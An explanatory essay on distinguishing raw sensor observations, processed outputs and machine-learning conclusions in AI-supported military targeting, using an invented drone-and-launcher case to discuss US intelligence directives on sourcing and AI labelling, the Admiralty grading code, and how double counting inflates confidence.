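# Separating sensor data, processed outputs and model-generated conclusions in AI-supported military decisions

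## Observations, processed outputs and model conclusions

Commanders in modern armed forces follow a battle largely on screens, which staff officers and software fill with material from cameras, radars, intercepted radio traffic, human informants and, increasingly, machine-learning models. This material is of three kinds. An *observation* is what a sensor or a human source recorded before anyone interpreted it, such as a video frame or an intercepted message. A *processed output* is something that analysts or fixed software procedures compiled from observations, such as a database entry or a finished report. A *model-generated conclusion* is a statement that a machine-learning model inferred and that no sensor recorded, such as "launcher", "hostile" or "recommend strike". All three can appear on screen in the same colours and typeface, and a commander who mistakes a conclusion for an observation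 may be much surer of a target than the evidence allows.

### From a warm shape to a recommended strike

In an invented case, a drone circles five kilometres from a farm road at two in the morning. Its infrared camera measures heat radiation on a grid of 640 by 512 points, thirty times a second. In one corner of the grid, a patch 24 points long and 6 wide is warmer than the ground around it. At that distance each point covers about half a metre, so the patch measures roughly twelve metres by three. The observation consists only of these measurements, to which the camera adds a time stamp and the drone's own position. The camera does not record colour, markings or anything hidden under a tarpaulin. The video also loses most of the fine differences in temperature, because the detector measures on a scale of 16,384 levels and the display has 256 shades of grey. Normally only the sensor operator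 and perhaps an imagery analyst watch this video.

Software then finds the warm patch in frame after frame and links the detections into a *track*, a running estimate of one object's position and movement. For every new frame, the tracker predicts the object's position, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The size of this shift depends on the errors in the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction has a standard error of 30 metres, the camera's measurement has one of 40 metres, and the errors are independent, the best weight for the measurement is 30² / (30² + 40²) = 0.36. The combined estimate then has a standard error of 24 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

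The track is a processed output. It adds information that no single frame contains, namely a speed, a heading, and the claim that the shape that went behind the trees is the same one that came out. It also discards the picture, so a track record holds perhaps a dozen numbers, compared with 327,680 in a frame. The track is shared much more widely than the video, since every headquarters on the network can display it as a symbol on a map, in this case without the 24 metres drawn around it.

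A classifier, a model trained on thousands of hand-labelled images, then processes the warm patch cut out of the video. For each category *i* on its list, it computes a raw score z(i), then converts the scores into fractions that add up to one, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). The result is launcher 0.87, lorry 0.09, crane 0.04. The launcher label adds a category and implies a purpose, firing missiles. The 0.87 is a *confidence score*. It is a probability only if the model is calibrated, so that about 87 of every 100 shapes with that score are launchers. Because the fractions must add up to one across the list, the model still labels a milk tanker, which is not on the list, as a launcher, a lorry or a crane. The analyst at the imagery workstation can read all three scores, but the map in the command post shows only a red launcher symbol.

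A planning model now combines the label with the track's position, a list of friendly batteries in range and a table of priorities. The commander first sees its one-line recommendation to strike with rocket artillery within twelve minutes. That line adds a judgment about the threat and about what is worth doing. It leaves out the lower-ranked options, including keeping the drone overhead for another twenty minutes. It also leaves out the label's score of 0.87, because the planning model accepts any label above 0.80, and a label at 0.81 has the same effect as one at 0.99.

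To trace that line back to the warm shape, the staff needs *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what people or software did to it. Here, that record would consist of the planning model's version, the classifier's full scores, the track's history and the numbers of the video frames it came from.

### Doctrine and data fusion

Armed forces sorted information by stage of processing long before they had machine-learning classifiers. *Joint Intelligence* (2013), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's keystone publication on intelligence doctrine, distinguishes data, information and intelligence. Under this doctrine, sensor data becomes information once processing has made it intelligible. Information becomes intelligence once analysts relate it to other information, consider it in the light of past experience and draw conclusions. Unlike information alone, intelligence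 allows prediction and shows how the commander's possible courses of action differ.

The doctrine divides intelligence work into six categories: staffs plan the effort, collect material, process and exploit it, analyse it to produce intelligence, pass the results to users, and evaluate how well each of these steps went. Soldiers often speak of PED (processing, exploitation and dissemination), which makes raw collection readable and gets it to whoever needs it. Processing and exploitation covers decryption, translation, a first reading of imagery, and the conversion and correlation of data. All-source analysis comes afterwards. The newsletter pangearesearch, in *The Processing & Exploitation Phase of the Intelligence Cycle*, reports the same six categories in the 2022 edition of the doctrine.

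The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow staffs to run steps at the same time or skip them, and want important unanalysed information to reach the commander and the analyst simultaneously. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) uses the term *combat information* for "unevaluated data" that skips analysis and goes straight to the tactical commander because it is too perishable or too critical to wait. A commander who has raw and finished material on one screen is therefore following doctrine, and the labels on the material have to distinguish the two because the sequence of steps does not.

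American and British forces use "processing" to mean different things. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* defines it as the function that converts collected information into intelligence, including most of what Americans call analysis. An American officer who hears that an item is "processed" may therefore assume that nobody has interpreted it yet, while a British officer may assume that somebody has.

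A larger difficulty is that the 2013 ladder ranks material by usefulness and assumes that an analyst produces the material on its top rung, intelligence. The output "Launcher, recommend strike" has the features of intelligence, since it is predictive and distinguishes one course of action from another. But the ladder has no rung for it, because no analyst related pieces of information to each other or drew a conclusion to produce it.

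Engineers use a different scheme. *Data fusion* means combining reports from several sources into one estimate; it works well when the sources are independent and badly when two of them rest on the same observation, which amounts to double counting. In the late 1980s a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), an American defence research body, divided fusion into levels. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), several of whom shaped the model, describe its present form. Applied to the farm road, it looks like this:

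- Level 0 estimates signals and features, such as the edges of the warm patch.
- Level 1 estimates the state of an individual object: where it is, how fast it is moving, what it is.
- Level 2 estimates relations between objects. A launcher beside a radar and two supply vehicles may be part of a battery. Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment*, gives the analysis of an enemy's force structure as an example.
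- Level 3 estimates courses of action and outcomes, for instance that the battery will fire before dawn. Threat assessment belongs here.
- Level 4 estimates the state of the system itself, such as a drift in the camera's aim.

The levels do not cover deciding what to do about any of this. Steinberg and colleagues separate estimation from control and put control under resource management. A recommended strike is therefore not a fusion product, although the same software may produce it.

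The JDL levels classify statements by what they are about, while the three kinds of information classify them by where they came from, so statements at the same level can be of different kinds, and vice versa. Level 1, for example, includes both the track and the label "launcher", and the original JDL definition of fusion lists "position and identity estimates" together.

| Item in the launcher case | Kind | US joint doctrine | JDL model |
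|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared frames | Observation | Data | Input to Level 0 |
| Track with a 24-metre error | Processed output | Information | Level 1 |
| "Launcher, 0.87" | Model-generated conclusion | No clear place; reads like information | Level 1 |
| "Recommend strike" | Model-generated conclusion | No clear place; reads like intelligence | Resource management |
| An analyst's report on the battery | Processed output | Intelligence | Levels 2 and 3 |

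### Where the borders blur

Sensors rarely deliver raw data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that collection systems increasingly process intercepted signals automatically and quickly. In their example, a receiver picks up a radar's frequency, pulse rate and bandwidth. Software compares these with the known values of a particular radar, and the analyst gets "the essential fact" instead of a mass of measurements. But the match is an inference rather than an established fact, and it can be wrong if two radars have overlapping values or if the library of known radars lacks the one that is transmitting.

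A single data message can mix processed outputs with model conclusions. Navtech Radar, which makes road-traffic radars, publishes a sample track message that contains a position, a speed, the classification "Large Vehicle" with a probability of 0.79, and a threat level of "Warning". Only the field names distinguish the estimates of position and speed from the guess about the object's type and the judgement about its threat. The message also records two "coasts", a tracking term for updates in which the software had no detection and predicted the object's position instead, so even a track with no classification or threat level can contain positions that no sensor observed.

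Observations and model outputs are even harder to tell apart in images. When a classifier draws a box around the warm shape in a video, the box moves with the vehicle and looks like part of the camera's recording. The shape is an observation and the box is a model's output, but a screenshot in a briefing combines them into one image. Finished reports can also blur such differences. The sentence "A launcher moved to the farm at 02:14 and is preparing to fire" combines a time from the track, an identification and a forecast without distinguishing between them. Intelligence agencies have written rules on marking judgments and citing sources for this reason.

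Sometimes the intermediate step is missing. Steinberg and colleagues caution against reading the JDL levels as a sequence and point out that machine-learning methods may infer a situation directly from measurements. Such a model could go from infrared video to "battery preparing to fire" without producing a track or a list of objects for a person to inspect.

Most of these cases can be settled by identifying which step first supplied a statement's content. Each statement is classified separately, regardless of the document or image it appears in. An observation is what a sensor or human source registered, even if the device filtered or compressed it by a fixed procedure. A processed output is what a fixed procedure or an analyst worked out from observations, and any judgments the analyst added need to be marked as judgments. A model-generated conclusion is what a trained model inferred, and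 it remains one even if fixed procedures or people process it later. If nobody can establish a statement's origin, the cautious choice is to assume that a model generated it.

By this rule, the radar match is a processed output if the software looks values up in a table, and a model-generated conclusion if a trained network does the matching. A blurred frame sharpened by a fixed filter is still an observation. If a trained network enlarges the frame and fills in plausible detail, the new detail is a model-generated conclusion, even if it looks like a photograph. An alarm that goes off whenever two "launchers" come within a kilometre of each other follows a fixed rule, but it is also a model-generated conclusion because the rule runs on labels from a classifier. If an analyst copies "launcher" into a report, the label is still a model-generated conclusion, but if the analyst goes back to the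 frames, measures the shape and independently decides that it is a launcher, that decision is the analyst's own judgment.

The rule depends on who or what does the inferring because staffs have to check each kind of information differently. They can look at an observation again, question an analyst about reasons, and read a fixed procedure line by line. They can't question a trained model as they would a colleague, or read it as they would a written rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that machine-learning systems are more prone to fail in ways that testing cannot anticipate. One can object that the rule makes too much of who or what does the inferring. Steinberg and colleagues find an older version of the JDL model, which split fusion into a machine part and a human part, "a bit anthropocentric". They are right that machines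 can do the higher levels and people the lower ones, but the rule does not rank reliability. A good classifier may well beat a tired analyst, and a decoy with a heater inside will yield an accurate observation of the wrong thing.

### The systems that put it all on one screen

A *decision-support system* is software that gathers and analyses information and may recommend actions, while a person makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the military use of these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Such rules always give the same output for the same input, and a person can find the rule that produced it. Newer systems learn from data. The ICRC explains that such a system identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data.

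Newer systems also combine many models. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on the company's own material, Palantir's MetaConstellation takes in satellite, radar, acoustic and shipping data as well as social media posts. Image models detect and track objects, language models search text for hostile actors and their intentions, fixed rules set by the user trigger alerts, and an operator can question the system in plain English. A single paragraph of its answer can contain observations, processed outputs and model conclusions. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery, is the best-known related system.

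These systems draw on a shared operational picture and contribute to it. The Department of Defense calls it the common operational picture and defines it as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) sets out how staffs build it. Lower headquarters consolidate their tracks and forward them to a fusion centre, which reconciles them into a picture for the whole theatre. The inputs include sensor tracks, situation reports that people type by hand, spoken reports from the field, weather and logistics information, and both raw and processed imagery. Staffs filter the information at each stage, and under the instruction recipients are expected to understand the effects of the filtering.

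That Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction defines a track as "a single entity reported on the COP", such as an aircraft or a ship. An engineer treats the track as an estimate of the aircraft, with an error, while a user of the picture treats it as the aircraft itself. The data links that feed the picture do little to correct this. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual, they carry processed track reports whose accuracy depends on the sensor, and algorithms determine which of the units holding a track reports its location. If two ships hold the same aircraft at slightly different positions, the other units on the network receive only one position.

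The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Operating Policy* (2024) makes the system behind the American picture the authoritative data source for numerous other systems, so what enters the picture can spread widely. The policy also requires anyone who wants a two-way connection to coordinate it with the Joint Staff. This requirement matters more when models are connected, because a classifier that takes tracks from the picture and writes labels back into it would put its conclusions in the source that other software uses for facts.

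### Why staffs want conclusions

Staffs don't insist on raw feeds because nobody could watch them all. The drone over the farm road produces 1,296,000 frames in a twelve-hour night, and ten such drones produce about thirteen million. *AI in Military C2-Systems*, written by van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues for NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, describes commanders who once relied on limited data and their staff's manual work, and who now face more data than people can fully process, to the point where it can paralyse decisions. The paper proposes condensing the data as it moves up the chain of command without losing relevant facts. This is hard because whoever or whatever condenses the data has to know beforehand which facts will turn out to be relevant, including those that don't look relevant at the time, such as the lorry at 0.09.

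Speed is the other reason, because launchers drive away. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the study the ICRC comments on, cites estimates that the time needed to find, recognise and analyse a target could fall from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. The ICRC accepts that tempo can bring a military advantage but notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties. Somebody might have used some of the time that software saves to look at the video.

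Time pressure also changes the form of the output. Van Rijn and colleagues divide the functions of AI in command systems into description, prediction and prescription, and the ICRC expects a shift towards prescription. The ICRC's example of a descriptive output is that a vehicle "is classified as an armoured fighting vehicle". Its prescriptive example is 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank which poses a threat, with a recommendation to use long-range artillery. The prescriptive output contains four claims but only one confidence figure: the object is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, it is a threat, and artillery is the best response. If the 85% came from an image classifier, it covers only the first claim, and the other three have no stated confidence.

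## Written rules on sourcing, judgment and AI labels

If an American intelligence analyst wrote a recommendation that made four claims and gave only one confidence figure, it would break several rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 members of the US intelligence community, issues these rules as Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). The directives on analytic standards and on sourcing predate today's AI systems, while one from January 2025 deals with AI.

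### Separating information from judgment

ODNI issued the first version of ICD 203 in 2007, after US intelligence agencies had wrongly estimated in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which replaced it, contains nine tradecraft standards for analytic products. The third says products should "clearly distinguish" underlying intelligence information from assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong.

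The sentence "A launcher moved to the farm at 02:14 and is preparing to fire" fails this standard. A version that meets it might read: "Infrared video shows a vehicle about twelve metres long reaching the farm at 02:14. We judge that it is very likely a launcher and likely to fire before dawn. We assume that it is not a decoy; if it is, neither judgment holds." To meet the fourth standard, on plausible alternatives, the report should also say that the vehicle could be a lorry and mention signs that would point to one, such as a crew unloading crates.

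ICD 203 prescribes words for seven bands of likelihood, and here its wording changes from "should" to "must". "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Allies also tie words to probability ranges, but their ranges differ. In the British yardstick, "likely" covers roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%, with deliberate gaps between the bands. NATO's 2016 intelligence doctrine has five bands, and "likely" covers 60–90%. A probability of 87% is therefore "very likely" in an American report, "highly likely" in a British one and "likely" in a NATO one.

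ICD 203 separates likelihood from an analyst's confidence in a judgment, which depends on the quantity and quality of the source material and how well the analyst knows the topic. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A classifier's "confidence score" confuses the two because its name suggests the strength of the evidence, while staffs read it as a likelihood. An officer who reports a score of 0.87 as "high confidence that it is a launcher" is making a claim about the quality of the evidence, which the classifier did not measure.

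ICD 203 allows analysts to present a whole product visually, but the analytic content of the visuals should still meet its other standards. A red launcher symbol on an agency's map would need some mark of its uncertainty, just as a sentence about the launcher would.

ICD 203 has no separate category for a model's conclusion. The label "launcher" fits the definition of a judgment because it is a conclusion drawn from information. But the third standard refers to *analysts'* assumptions and judgments, and a model made this one. An analyst in a hurry could list the label as underlying information, next to the video, and a reviewer might well accept it.

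### Citing sources and citing models

The companion directive, ICD 206, is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also from 2015. It requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. The endnote names the originator, the date and an identifier for retrieving the source. A *source descriptor*, preferably in the main text, describes whatever affects the source's quality, such as its age, its access to the facts or the chance of enemy deception.

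Two clauses matter particularly for AI. Analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in a usable form, which in the launcher case points towards the video rather than the map symbol. ODNI also "strongly" encourages, but does not require, a summary of all the sources that identifies which ones meaningfully corroborate each other. This summary is the directive's best protection against double counting, because an analyst who writes one honestly will notice if a drone report and a separate software alert both rest on the same two minutes of video.

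ICD 206 does not mention AI. ODNI filled part of the gap on 2 December 2024 with Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, which replaced an unpublished text from 2017. According to Federal News Network, the standard covers the citation of both classification models and generative AI, and applies to all-source analysis and open-source reporting. Pangea Research, a website on intelligence methods, writes that the standard in effect treats an AI tool as a source. The citation should describe the model's access and record, as an analyst would for a human informant. For image recognition, this means the training data, the accuracy rate and the analyst's confidence threshold. For a text generator, it includes the model version and the prompt, because changing either can produce a different summary of the same reports.

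If a commercial provider supplies the data but did not create it, the citation should also identify the original owner, where the data is hosted and what the provider changed. If a fast-changing source shaped the product's conclusions, analysts must keep a record of that source for at least a year.

*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post by Mason for the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces the standard's example descriptor for a generative-AI source. The descriptor contains only the platform's name and the prompt, which asks for a formally worded report on the history of Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader could enter the prompt again but could not learn from the descriptor what the platform's error rate is or whether anyone had opened the cited articles.

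The standard covers only publicly available information, commercially available information and intelligence that analysts derive from them, although its list of models suggests a wider scope. According to MeriTalk, the products covered include all-source products and stand-alone open-source reports. If the same classifier finds a launcher in a commercial satellite image and in infrared video from a military drone, the standard's detailed rules on citing AI apply only to the satellite image. The drone video is outside the standard's scope, so only the general rules of ICD 206 apply to it.

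### Telling recipients that AI was involved

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, "such as through a watermark", when they receive data that the intelligence community's AI "produced or substantially influenced". Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject AI findings when appropriate, and they remain responsible for the analysis and its outcomes. Agencies must keep data traceable from AI inputs to AI outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". They must also list their models in a central registry, so a watermark could in principle lead to a particular model's entry.

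The exemptions are broad:

- Agencies may omit the notice when operational needs, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.
- Apart from its section on managing risk, the directive does not apply to free public AI that an agency uses unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who pastes unclassified text into a free chatbot therefore has no duty under ICD 505 to label the answer, although the citation rules may still apply.
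- It does not apply to tests of products that an agency is considering buying.
- Some intelligence agencies belong to a larger department, such as the Department of Defense. For them, the directive does not apply to AI that the department provides, if they do not use it for intelligence and do not host it on the community's networks.

ICD 505 also leaves "substantially influenced" undefined. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) describes AI that the FBI uses to evaluate and prioritise tips from the public. If an agent reads only the tips at the top of the list, a model has shaped the resulting report even though it wrote none of the text. The directive's definition of AI, by contrast, could be read too broadly. It covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions", which could include even a conventional tracker that predicts an aircraft's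 next position. If agencies read it that way, nearly everything on the map would carry a watermark, and the watermark would no longer distinguish a track from the label "hostile".

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, has a more specific label. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then its director, described it in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. A template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) surrounds every AI-generated product, including those that reach combatant commanders and the president. Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first US intelligence agency to do this routinely. A matrix in the template shows whether a machine exploited the image, disseminated it, or both. Software fills in the matrix from information in the product. NGA has not published the template.

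The distinction is useful because automating the identification carries different risks from automating the reporting. If an analyst identifies the launcher and software sends the report, the identification is a human judgment delivered quickly. If a model identifies it and a person sends the report, the central claim is a model-generated conclusion, and the person may or may not have studied the image. If both steps are automatic, the report may go out without anyone at NGA looking at the image. Whitworth's description of the products as "100 percent machine-generated" fits only this last case, so readers need the matrix as well as that phrase. As he described it, the matrix applies to a whole product, but a page with nine vehicles labelled by a model and one corrected by an analyst would need ten separate marks to show where each label came from.

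The public lists show no new version of any of these texts in 2026. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still gave the 2015 dates for ICD 203 and 206, December 2024 for ICS 206-01 and January 2025 for ICD 505. ODNI's own list still included ICD 206 and its standard. This is weak evidence that no newer versions exist, because the federation's list omits known amendments. One of them adjusted ICD 505 to President Trump's orders of January 2025 but left the clauses on labels and traceability in place. A further revision would not be surprising, since the Director must review the community's AI policies at least once a year, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the US Code.

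The policy around ICD 505 has changed more than the directive's text. The directive still refers to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memo directs the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. ICD 505 takes its minimum risk practices from a national security memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024. Even if the White House withdrew that memorandum, the labelling duty would not lapse automatically, because it is a clause of ICD 505 itself.

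### What grade could a model receive?

British and other NATO forces have an older tool for the same purpose, often called the Admiralty code. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. NATO doctrine calls this step evaluation and places it before analysis. The US Army uses nearly the same scale for human sources, whereas ICD 206 relies on prose descriptions.

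| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging reliability | 6 | No basis for judging truth |

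Evaluators are supposed to assign the two marks independently. A report can be marked B5 if a trusted informant passes on an absurd rumour, or E1 if three other sources confirm what a known liar reports. F means that the source's reliability is unknown, not that the source is bad.

Analysts could give a model a letter grade for reliability based on its record, as they do with informants. If a classifier has labelled 2,000 vehicles in similar terrain, at similar range and with the same camera, and analysts later confirmed 1,900 of the labels, B is a reasonable grade. The grade holds only for those conditions. In snow, or against an enemy who has started to build decoys, the grade should be F. It should also return to F after an untested update, because an update can change the model overnight in every headquarters at once, which rarely happens with informants.

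The credibility number is harder to assign because it depends on how a claim compares with other information. The classifier's score of 0.87 cannot be used to set it because the score comes from the same image as the claim. "Launcher" might start at 3 and improve to 1 if an intercepted radio message independently places a missile crew at the farm. Running a second classifier on the same video would not justify that change, and two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes even on different images.

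It can also be unclear which source the letter describes. In a drone report, the camera may deserve an A and the classifier a D. Grading the whole report B hides the classifier's unreliability, while grading it D discredits a good observation. It would be better to grade the observation and the model's conclusion separately. The code allows this but does not require it, because it was designed for people and documents rather than chains of software.

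### Pfaff's test for trusting a model

Even an accurate label and a fair grade do not settle when a commander should act on a model's conclusion. Pfaff (2026) first asks whether anyone can check the output, in *Fighting with Data*, an August monograph from the US Army War College. If a classifier reports a tank, an operator can check the sensor data. Trust can then rest on the model's performance: whether testers have validated it, how well it performs in varied conditions, how often it has succeeded in use, and what experts think of its assumptions. Pfaff concedes that this is simple in concept but difficult in practice. If the sensor data shows only a warm patch of 24 points by 6, the operator may not be able to tell whether it is a tank either.

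A plan or an estimate of the enemy's intent has no comparable answer that anyone can look up in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether it was right, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a spurious correlation. By the test of whether a conclusion can be checked, the "launcher" label and the "recommend strike" line need different treatment, although both are model-generated conclusions.

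Some outputs look calculated but are guesses. Pfaff gives the example of Scale Donovan, a planning-support platform built on language models. It lacks the tools to calculate distances and terrain, so it guesses when asked to account for movement rates. A line such as "enemy battalion arrives in 4 hours 20 minutes" looks like a processed output that software calculated from a map and a speed. On such a platform it would be a model-generated conclusion, which a staff officer could check by measuring the distance on a map.

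For conclusions that nobody can verify, Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole arrangement of people, data and software fits its environment. The monograph sets out thirteen metrics in three groups:

- *Representational fit* covers the picture itself, including its accuracy, its resilience, and whether it shows the limits of what the system knows. Staffs would count how many real anomalies a model catches, how many it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.
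- *Inferential fit* covers explanations. Staff officers list competing hypotheses, including the hypothesis that nothing unusual is happening, and score how well each one explains, ignores or contradicts the evidence. They then check the hypotheses against doctrine and wider knowledge, and compare the result with the commander's own threshold for action.
- *Output and adaptability fit* covers results over time. The staff rescores the metrics in every cycle and watches whether decisions improve as feedback comes in.

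The scoring of hypotheses is the most usable part. It would bring the lorry and the milk tanker back into the discussion after the planning model had dropped them. But Pfaff has not tested the metrics on a staff or set pass marks for them. Pfaff also accepts that the threshold for action is subjective and that a decision can't be fully assessed until after it has been carried out, which is too late to help the commander make it.

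Pfaff's framework could make overconfidence worse by adopting "cognitive resonance" as a design standard. Other researchers define this as a measure of how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. A model whose recommendations always matched what the commander already believed would score close to the maximum. Pfaff warns elsewhere in the monograph that trust based on experience can reinforce people's biases, and this warning also applies to resonance. Staffs would have to measure resonance alongside accuracy and treat a high score on resonance alone as a reason for suspicion.

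### Where the rules stop

Most of the American rules apply to analytic products and to organisations in the intelligence community. An army corps's fire-support section, which matches weapons to targets, is not part of that community. If its targeting software labels a launcher and recommends a strike, neither ICD 203 nor ICD 505 applies, and the section has similar duties only if the Department of Defense imposes them. Unevaluated combat information is not an analytic product, so ICD 203 does not require anyone to separate the facts in it from the judgments. Separate instructions govern how tracks reach the common operational picture.

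Within the intelligence community, ICD 206 covers only the types of product that the agencies themselves put on a central list, in consultation with ODNI. For urgent work, including "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", an agency may send a product without full sourcing, then reissue it with the sources as soon as feasible and within 30 days. The planning model recommended a rocket strike on the farm within twelve minutes. The exception is sensible, since a warning of an attack should not wait for source citations, but it means that the sources may arrive after the decision in the cases where a mistake about them would do the most harm.

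Labels are also easy to lose. Suppose a watch officer takes a screenshot of the map, crops it to fit a slide and types "Launcher at farm, 02:14" underneath. The crop removes a border like NGA's, and the typed caption doesn't carry over any watermark from the original file. The colonel who receives the slide is still receiving AI-produced data, but perhaps nobody in the room knows it. The traceability clause in ICD 505 helps an investigator who starts from the original system, but it does little for a colonel who has only the slide.

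When an agency prepares a less classified copy of a report, perhaps for an ally, ICD 206 directs it to modify the sourcing information or, if necessary, remove it. A standard document identifier, which is unclassified, may remain as the only part of the endnote, and someone with the right clearance can use it to find the full version. An officer retyping the information could also preserve this link by including the identifier.

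The most durable label is probably an ordinary sentence, such as "A classifier labelled the vehicle a launcher; no analyst has checked the video." Unlike a coloured border, it survives screenshots, translations and phone calls. ICD 206 already states a preference for source descriptors in the main text. The War College monograph has a weaker label below its foreword: "This text was created with AI assistance." Readers can learn from it that AI had some part in the foreword, but not which sentences it affected, which tool produced them or who checked the result. A commander would need all of those details for a summary of enemy movements.

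Agencies must evaluate their own products against ICD 203 and report each year to ODNI, which prepares findings for Congress. ICD 505 adds periodic audits of AI systems. Those reviews could show how often analysts actually separate information from judgment. Whitworth's account describes a label that one agency was actually using, but it relies on the word of the official in charge and doesn't cover how readers responded. Even if an agency marked every product correctly, commanders could still treat a machine-labelled launcher exactly like one that an analyst had spent an hour examining.

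## Why merging them inflates confidence, in probability terms

A commander who gives a machine's label the same weight as an analyst's independent finding can become much surer of a target even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Basic probability shows how large this error can get when a screen displays observations, processed outputs and model conclusions in the same way.

### One video counted three times

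Before the drone arrives, the staff gives any large vehicle on this road a 10% chance of being a launcher, which is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the new evidence if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by its probability if the vehicle is something else:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | launcher) / P(evidence | not a launcher)

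If nine in ten launchers look like this warm shape on infrared video, and so does one in ten other large vehicles, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the starting odds of 1:9 by this ratio gives 9:9, so the probability that the vehicle is a launcher rises from 10% to 50%.

A language model then summarises the drone report for the command post and writes "probable launcher at the farm". A staff officer who takes this for a second report multiplies by 9 again and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The red symbol on the map looks like a third report, and counting it brings the odds to 81 to 1, or about 99%, even though all three items come from the same video.

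The correct ratio for the summary is P(summary | video, launcher) / P(summary | video, not a launcher). The language model's only input was the drone report, so once the staff has taken the video into account, the summary is equally likely whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 50% regardless of how well the model writes.

Other sources fall in between. A second camera on the same drone might have a ratio of 2, because haze or a tarpaulin would affect both cameras. That would raise the probability to 67%. An intercepted message from a missile crew might have a ratio of 9 or more. The staff needs to know each item's provenance to choose between these values.

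Double counting also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the drone now films the crew unloading crates, which is nine times as likely if the vehicle is a lorry as if it is a launcher. A staff that put the probability of a launcher at 50% lowers it to 10% and calls off the strike, while a staff that had reached 99% by double counting lowers it only to 90%.

Position estimates have the same problem. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, measure information as the inverse of the variance (the squared standard error). If two estimates contain separate information 1/A and 1/B and share information 1/Γ, treating them as independent gives total information of 1/A + 1/B + 2/Γ. This counts the shared information twice, so the stated error is too small.

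Forsling and colleagues simulate a car and a truck that each track a white van approaching a junction and exchange their estimates. Combining the estimates by simple addition works fairly well at first. As the double counting builds up, confidence in the combined estimate grows so high that new measurements get too little weight, and the estimate overshoots when the van turns. They show only one run, but they call the behaviour typical.

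Overconfidence grows fastest when estimates go back and forth, which *State Estimation* (2026) calls circular reasoning. Suppose two headquarters each have an independent estimate of the launcher's position with a standard error of 40 metres. Each estimate counts as one unit of information. The first headquarters adds the other's estimate to its own and correctly has two units. It sends the result back, and the second headquarters adds it to its own unit and gets three, although only two exist. Further exchanges give 5, 8, 13 and 21. After six messages the stated error is 40 / √21, or about 9 metres, but the evidence supports only 40 / √2, or about 28 metres.

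Errors can be related even if nobody shares a report. Forsling and colleagues point out that an object's unpredictable movements affect every tracker following it. If two trackers both assume that the launcher will drive straight and it turns, both will be wrong in the same direction. Sensors that interfere with each other can also make related errors.

### Four likely steps make a doubtful conclusion

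The recommendation to strike depends on four claims: the vehicle is a launcher, it belongs to the enemy, it carries live missiles, and its crew is preparing to fire. Suppose that each claim is 90% likely if the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The claims need not be independent, because each 90% is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

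The map may present each claim as a plain fact. For example, it may show a red symbol for a hostile launcher, labelled "armed" and "preparing to fire". Each claim is probably true on its own, but the screen does not show that they are less likely to all be true together. For the whole chain to reach 90%, each step would have to be about 97% likely.

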